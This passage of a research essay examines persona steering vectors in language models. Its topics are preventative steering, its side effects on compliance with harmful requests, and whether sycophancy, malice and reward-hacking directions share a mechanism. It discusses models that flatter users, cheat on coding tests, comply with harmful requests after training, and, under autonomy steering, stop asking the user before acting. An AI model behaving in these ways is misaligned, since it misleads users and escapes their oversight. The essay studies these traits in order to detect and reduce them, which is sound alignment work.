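At these coefficients, both steering methods brought hallucination back to its original level. Preventative steering kept far more of the new knowledge and left MMLU scores intact, while subtracting the vector afterwards lowered them substantially. But preventative steering still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, a loss that MMLU scores don't reflect.

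The simple model also predicts that training on harmless data with the added vector should leave the finished model with less of the trait than it had before training. If $r$ is zero, then $w = -a$, so the weights learn to cancel the added vector. Chen and Arditi tested this with normal medical answers and with answers the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, and malice stayed at zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

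Preventative steering could also help explain why training on wrong maths answers increases all three traits. Researchers could train a model on those answers while adding only the malice vector, then measure sycophancy and hallucination. If the three traits depend on a shared component, the malice vector should supply part of it, so sycophancy and hallucination should increase less than they do without steering. If the data pushes the model along three unrelated directions, only the increase in malice should shrink. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind.

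### Does preventing one trait change other behaviour?

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering changes how three models respond to harmful requests. MMLU doesn't measure this because it tests knowledge. They trained each model on data that induces either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector with coefficients from 0 to 3.

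The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test. The last column gives the score for the trait the researchers were trying to prevent. Without steering, this score was between 89% and 100%.

| Model and training data | Compliance at coefficient 0 | Compliance at coefficient 3 | Trait score at coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
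| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Adding the hallucination vector during training made the finished models much less willing to help with harmful requests, but reduced hallucination only modestly. Most of the drop in compliance came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. MMLU varied by only a few points and coherence was steady, so the drop would not have shown up in either measure.

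Before any steering, models trained on hallucination data complied with 61% to 91% of the harmful requests, compared with 8% to 48% for models trained on sycophancy data. This is surprising if we think of sycophancy as an excessive tendency to please, which might be expected to make a model refuse less. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weaken refusals and that much of the effect of steering is to counteract this.

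One possible explanation is that a model trained on confidently invented answers, which never decline a question, also learns not to decline harmful requests. If the hallucination vector includes a tendency to answer no matter what, adding the vector during training would leave less of that tendency for the weights to learn. This could explain why refusals recover, but not why hallucination itself recovers so little.

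The experiment shows that training a model for one trait can have a large effect on behaviour that the trait's name doesn't suggest. It doesn't show that hallucination training makes a model malicious, because a model that helps with a harmful request may just be following instructions.

The results for sycophancy are much less clear because they differ between tests. On Llama, compliance rose on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on unsafe requests from XSTest, another test of refusals. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance didn't change on HarmBench and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%. Hallucination steering also had a smaller benefit on XSTest, where compliance levelled off at 25–30% on Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% on Qwen2.5-14B.

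Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. If the HarmBench figures came from 400 requests, the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama would be about 1.7 standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs. The fall from 72.3% to 4.4% is much less likely to be due to chance.

Preventative steering also removed less of the targeted trait here than in Chen and Arditi's experiments. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, and their new facts probably pushed the model less strongly towards hallucination than data designed to induce it. In the simple model, $a$ was probably still well below $r$ at a coefficient of 3. Stronger steering might suppress the traits further, but its effect on refusals would be hard to predict. On Llama, compliance under hallucination steering fell to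 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3.

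## What do similar trait directions imply?

Even a clearly positive cosine similarity between the sycophancy and malice vectors would not show that one mechanism produces both traits, because the similarity has several other possible explanations. Two traits can also share a mechanism when their vectors are at right angles. Researchers might still infer a common mechanism, perhaps one that also produces reward hacking, because flattering users, cheating on coding tests and manipulating people seem to be much the same behavior.

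### Four explanations for a positive cosine

The most worrying explanation is that a single disposition drives several traits. Training rewards a model for answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, so the model might acquire a general tendency to do whatever earns a high rating. This tendency would lead to flattery when a user likes praise and to reward hacking when a test is badly written, and it might lead to manipulation when a person stands in the way. Each trait vector would then contain the direction for this tendency. The best evidence is that training on mistaken maths answers raised sycophancy, malice and hallucination together. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* also mentions a rough precedent in psychology, where people's scores on the Big Five personality traits correlate and some researchers extract one general factor from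 them.

The vectors may instead share a component for leaving the default assistant role, or for obeying an odd prompt, since the extraction prompts for every trait follow the same template. *The Assistant Axis* suggests that distance from the default assistant is a large part of how models represent characters. It reports an experiment in which three models played 275 roles, and identifies the main axis along which the resulting vectors vary. On a scale from 0 at one end of this axis to 1 at the other, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. A flatterer and a sadist are both far from the default assistant, which could be enough to make their vectors overlap.

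The overlap could also come from the model's training text. Flatterers in fiction are often schemers, like Uriah Heep in *David Copperfield*, who grovels to his employer while defrauding him. A model that predicts such text well has to learn that flattery and malice often go together. *PERSONA* attributes the similarity between its "nervous" and "careless" vectors to the same kind of association, since text about anxious people often describes them as distracted or clumsy. *The Assistant Axis* adds some support, since its main axes were nearly identical in the pretrained and finished versions of Gemma 2 27B. However, the pretrained version processed the finished model's answers instead of writing its own, so part of the match may come from using the same text. Even if a model has learned that flattery and malice often go together in characters, an assistant that flatters needn't be malicious.

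Finally, the judge's scores for different traits may overlap. The judge selects the answers used to compute each vector and later scores the steered answers. If it counts one kind of answer as both sycophantic and hallucinated, both vectors partly represent that kind of answer, and both scores rise whenever the model writes more of it.

Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings one trait at a time doesn't rule this out. For *PERSONA*, three experts rated 200 answers for personality traits, and GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with theirs. But people who dislike an answer may rate it badly on every trait, so the judge and the experts could agree closely about each trait and still confuse the traits with one another.

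These explanations can all be true at once, and some are hard to separate even in principle. Leaving the assistant role is partly a side effect of the extraction prompts, but it can also cause bad behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* reports that models gave fewer harmful or bizarre answers when their activations were kept from moving too far from the assistant end. Associations from the training text can also cause bad behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment, a model trained on wrong answers becomes malicious because it has learned which characters tend to give them.

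### How much of the vectors is shared?

A small calculation shows what a shared component does to the cosine. Suppose the sycophancy and malice vectors consist of a common part $g$ and a part of their own:

$$v_S = g + p_S, \qquad v_M = g + p_M.$$

Suppose also that $g$, $p_S$ and $p_M$ are all at right angles, that $g$ has length 1, and that $p_S$ and $p_M$ have length 2. Only $g$ contributes to the dot product, so $v_S \cdot v_M = 1$. Each vector has a squared length of $1 + 4 = 5$, and therefore

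$$\cos(v_S, v_M) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

If we remove $g$ from both vectors, only $p_S$ and $p_M$ remain, and their cosine is 0.

When the two separate parts are equally long and at right angles, as they are here, the cosine equals the share of each vector's squared length that lies along $g$. For example, a cosine of 0.2 means that a fifth of the squared length is shared. The calculation is the same whatever $g$ represents, so we can't use it to determine whether the shared part is a disposition to seek approval or the effect of being called an unusual assistant.

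To find out, researchers have to isolate $g$. Averaging only the two vectors doesn't work well, because the average, $g + (p_S + p_M)/2$, has a squared length of 3, and only a third of that comes from $g$. With 40 trait vectors built in the same way, the average would have a squared length of $1 + 4/40 = 1.1$, with about 91% coming from $g$. An average over gloomy, pedantic, poetic and cheerful characters should mostly contain the effect of playing a character at all, but if every trait is undesirable, the average will also contain whatever undesirable traits have in common.

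The test is then to remove the common part from the sycophancy vector, steer again and score the answers for every trait. Researchers should also steer with the common part alone. Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Source of the overlap | Steering with the common part alone | Steering with the rest of the sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| A single disposition | Sycophancy and malice both rise | Sycophancy rises less than it did with the full vector |
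| Leaving the assistant role | The model plays odd characters of many kinds | Sycophancy rises about as much as before |
| Associations in the training text | The model writes like a stock character, such as a scheming courtier | Sycophancy rises, with less malice as a side effect |
| The judge | Both scores rise, but tests with fixed answers show no change in one of the traits | The sycophancy score rises and the malice score doesn't |

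A single disposition and an association in the training text would be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a model playing a scheming courtier both flatters and schemes. Training a model on one trait and measuring the other is a better way to distinguish them. Misalignment rose only slightly after Baek and colleagues' sycophancy training, which counts against a single strong disposition.

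There doesn't seem to be a published version of the removal test for sycophancy and malice. The closest experiments use other traits.

### Forcing the directions apart

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that steering became weaker when all the Big Five directions were made perpendicular to one another, but gives no figure for the loss. The original directions overlapped considerably, with a cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and cosines of −0.41 to −0.55 between neuroticism and the other four traits. The researchers suggest that some traits depend on shared structure that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes the directions away from the model's normal activations.

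If they are right, the overlap isn't just clutter. But making two vectors perpendicular is different from removing what they share. In the example above, the usual way to make the sycophancy vector perpendicular to the malice vector is to subtract a fifth of the malice vector:

$$v_S - \tfrac{1}{5}v_M = \tfrac{4}{5}g + p_S - \tfrac{1}{5}p_M.$$

The new vector has a cosine of 0 with $v_M$ but still contains four fifths of the common part. It also contains a negative amount of $p_M$, so it pushes against whatever is specific to malice. This might make steering with it less effective, even if $g$ contributed nothing to sycophancy.

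A similar loss of steering power for sycophancy and malice would be hard to interpret. A single disposition behind both traits could explain it, but so could a shared component that only keeps the model's writing fluent.

### A large cosine with a small side effect

*PERSONA* tested more directly whether similar vectors have similar effects. Its "nervous" and "careless" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.601. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the nervous vector alone and scored the answers for both traits.

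| Coefficient of the nervous vector | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

Between coefficients of 0 and 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. The side effect had the sign the cosine suggests, but it was only 18% as large as the main effect.

This effect looks even smaller next to that of the careless vector itself, which raised the careless score from 2.8 to 83.8 with a coefficient of 1. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding the nervous vector with a coefficient of 2 moves the activations $2 \times 0.601 \approx 1.2$ times as far along the careless direction as the careless vector did, yet the careless score reached only 18.2. Perhaps the part that the vectors share isn't what makes answers careless. Or perhaps some other part of the nervous vector reduces carelessness,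 since anxious people often check things twice.

The two vectors also had opposite effects on safety. With no steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a test of refusals. The careless vector raised this to 29.1% and the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. The changes are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but they are a reason not to predict one vector's effects on safety from its similarity to another.

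If the sycophancy and malice vectors had a cosine of 0.6, we couldn't assume that pushing a model towards flattery would make it malicious. But even a small increase in malice would matter, because 15 points of malice are much worse than 15 points of carelessness. *PERSONA* ran this test on only one pair of similar traits, so other pairs may behave differently.

### Different directions with the same effect

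The opposite can happen too. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Jia Qing Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference), and the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether a prompt encourages or discourages the trait, then turned the probe into a steering vector. Yap tested steering on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B with 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at a moderate strength reduced the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and increased the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

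At the same strength, all five vectors made the model ask for help in fewer tasks, even the deference vector, which should have had the opposite effect. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly change the same tendency, whether to act or defer to the user. The kind of action did differ between vectors. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, which needed a higher strength to work well, 88% were web searches.

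The measures explain part of this result. Yap counted a task as autonomous if the model asked the user nothing and as deferential if it asked anything, so a rise in one is always a fall in the other. A task in which the model used no tools also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on the autonomy measure, but they mostly stopped the model from using tools. The other three vectors led to significantly more searching, coding and file use, so they may plausibly share a common tendency. Judges' scores for sycophancy and malice could also make those traits look more closely related than they are, and this would be harder to notice because a score doesn't show what the judge counted.

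The study also suggests that a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. The probes for risk-taking and tool use were applied to the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with $R^2$ values of 0.795 and 0.792. The vector from the tool-use probe made the model use more tools, but the vector from the risk probe made it ask fewer questions without making it do anything else instead. Yap takes this as evidence that the risk direction is correlated with bold behaviour but does not cause it.

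That conclusion is a little too strong. The risk vector slightly raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, which was the measure of risk-taking. Failure to steer can also depend on the set-up. Even the autonomy vector had no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, not while it read the prompt. Still, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control. If projections onto the sycophancy and malice vectors both predicted reward hacking, that would be useful for monitoring, but researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether either direction had caused it.

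These results also make it harder to rule out a shared mechanism. Several directions at one layer can affect the same decision at a later layer. For example, vectors for sycophancy and reward hacking could be perpendicular in the middle layers, yet both could increase a tendency in later layers to choose whatever earns approval.

### Less sycophancy without the sycophancy direction

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether vectors for ordinary roles could reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for that purpose. The role vectors came from the library that accompanies *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the difference between a model's activations in a role and in its default state. The purpose-built vector came from applying contrastive activation addition to about 2,000 pairs of labelled answers.

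They tested the vectors on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. Each question appeared with the answers in both orders. For each question they calculated

$$\log p(\text{matching answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers to agree. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards three critical roles: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. The table shows how much each vector changed the average of this quantity, and how much it changed the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user, in percentage points.

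| Vector | Gemma, log difference | Gemma, share agreeing | Qwen, log difference | Qwen, share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' coefficient | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at CAA's coefficient | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

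On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the CAA vector's reduction in the log difference on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. They reduced the share of questions on which the model agreed slightly more than CAA did on Gemma, but only about 62% as much on Qwen, mainly because the Judge vector seldom changed Qwen's final choice.

The role vectors' cosines with the CAA vector were all at most 0.17 in absolute value. On Gemma, the critical roles' cosines were zero or slightly positive. Because the CAA vector points towards sycophancy, the part of each of these vectors that lies along it should have made Gemma more sycophantic, if it had any effect. The reduction in sycophancy on Gemma must therefore depend on other directions.

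The random vectors weaken the Qwen result. Kelkar and colleagues steered with ten of them at the same strengths as the real ones. On Gemma, they had little effect, and every critical role was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond their average. On Qwen, they reduced the log difference by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond them. The CAA vector was only about one standard deviation beyond its own control. Some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy on Qwen may therefore be the effect of any disturbance of that size, and the 98% figure partly compares the effects of two such disturbances.

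Role vectors with a high cosine similarity to each other did not always have similar effects. On Gemma, the Judge vector was more similar to the Peacekeeper vector (cosine 0.65) than to the vector for either of the other critical roles. At the same strength, Judge reduced the log difference by 0.56 and Peacekeeper by only 0.05.

A role's name wasn't a reliable guide to its vector's effect on sycophancy either. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen the researchers chose to subtract both to reduce it.

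The low cosines probably reflect partly a difference in methods, since the CAA vector comes from single answer letters and the role vectors come from whole responses. Even the format of the prompts can change a vector considerably. Kelkar and colleagues didn't test a persona vector for sycophancy, which also comes from whole responses and might be closer to the role vectors.

A cosine near zero between the sycophancy and malice vectors wouldn't refute the claim that the two traits share a mechanism, since vectors that look unrelated can change the same behaviour. Reducing sycophancy by subtracting a malice vector wouldn't confirm the claim either, because subtracting or adding many other vectors might have the same effect.

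### Why behaviour doesn't single out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a general problem. Their proof begins with the observation that a small push to the activations changes the model's outputs in a nearly linear way:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v.$$

Here $o$ is the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token, and $J$ is a matrix that records how much each score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Suppose there is a direction $n$ that has no effect on the scores, so that $Jn = 0$. Then

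$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.$$

The vectors $v$, $v + n$, $v + 2n$, $v - 5n$ and infinitely many others point in different directions but have the same effect. Even a researcher who measured every output perfectly couldn't tell which of them the model uses to represent the trait.

Behaviour alone can't determine whether two traits have similar directions. Suppose activations have three entries and the third has no effect on later layers. Let the sycophancy vector be $(1, 0, 0)$ and the malice vector $(0, 1, 0)$, which have a cosine of 0. Changing them to $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$ raises the cosine to 0.8, while changing them to $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, -2)$ lowers it to −0.8. Both changes leave the vectors' effects the same.

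A persona vector is the difference between two average activations. Once researchers have fixed the answers, the layer and the method of averaging, that difference has exactly one value, and so does its cosine with another such difference. But the model's behaviour doesn't show whether this difference is the direction the model uses when it flatters someone without steering, or just one of many directions that would steer it equally well.

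The proof applies only to small pushes, while steering is often strong. The matrix $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. And there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, because a model scores many more tokens than an activation has entries. In practice, the argument probably supports only the weaker claim that many directions have little effect, which is still important.

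Venkatesh and Kurapath support the proof with experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then added random perpendicular vectors to them. Classifiers detected little change in the traits, with an average difference across the five of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. However, the added vectors had length one, which may be very short compared with an unscaled difference of averages.

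They also compared the models' next-token scores, this time adding vectors of the same length as the steering vector. These results fit the theory less well, since the perpendicular directions clearly affected the scores. On Qwen, the perpendicular vector changed the scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, depending on the trait. On Llama, it changed them 54% to 84% as much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, but we would expect that from geometry alone. If all the vectors have length $L$, the addition moves the activations by $L$, while the replacement moves them by about $\sqrt{2}\,L$ because it also removes the original vector. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio of the two score changes would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The ratios on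 Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

Another experiment used a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions but had similar effects. This could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or only that neither vector changed the sentiment of the answers much.

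The mathematical point survives these problems, and it suggests a better comparison than the cosine at the steering layer. Researchers could compare what the vectors do further on, for example with

$$\cos(Jv_S,\; Jv_M),$$

averaged over many prompts. Parts of the vectors that the later layers ignore drop out of this quantity. It would still be high if both vectors only made the model theatrical, so researchers would have to remove the effect of playing a role first.

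To include reward hacking, researchers would need a third vector, extracted from cheating and honest answers to the same coding problems. If the three vectors changed later activations in the same way, researchers could take a model that shows flattery, cheating and malice without steering, block that change, and see whether all three behaviors declined. If they did, and fluency and general ability stayed intact, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than any cosine similarity between the vectors.
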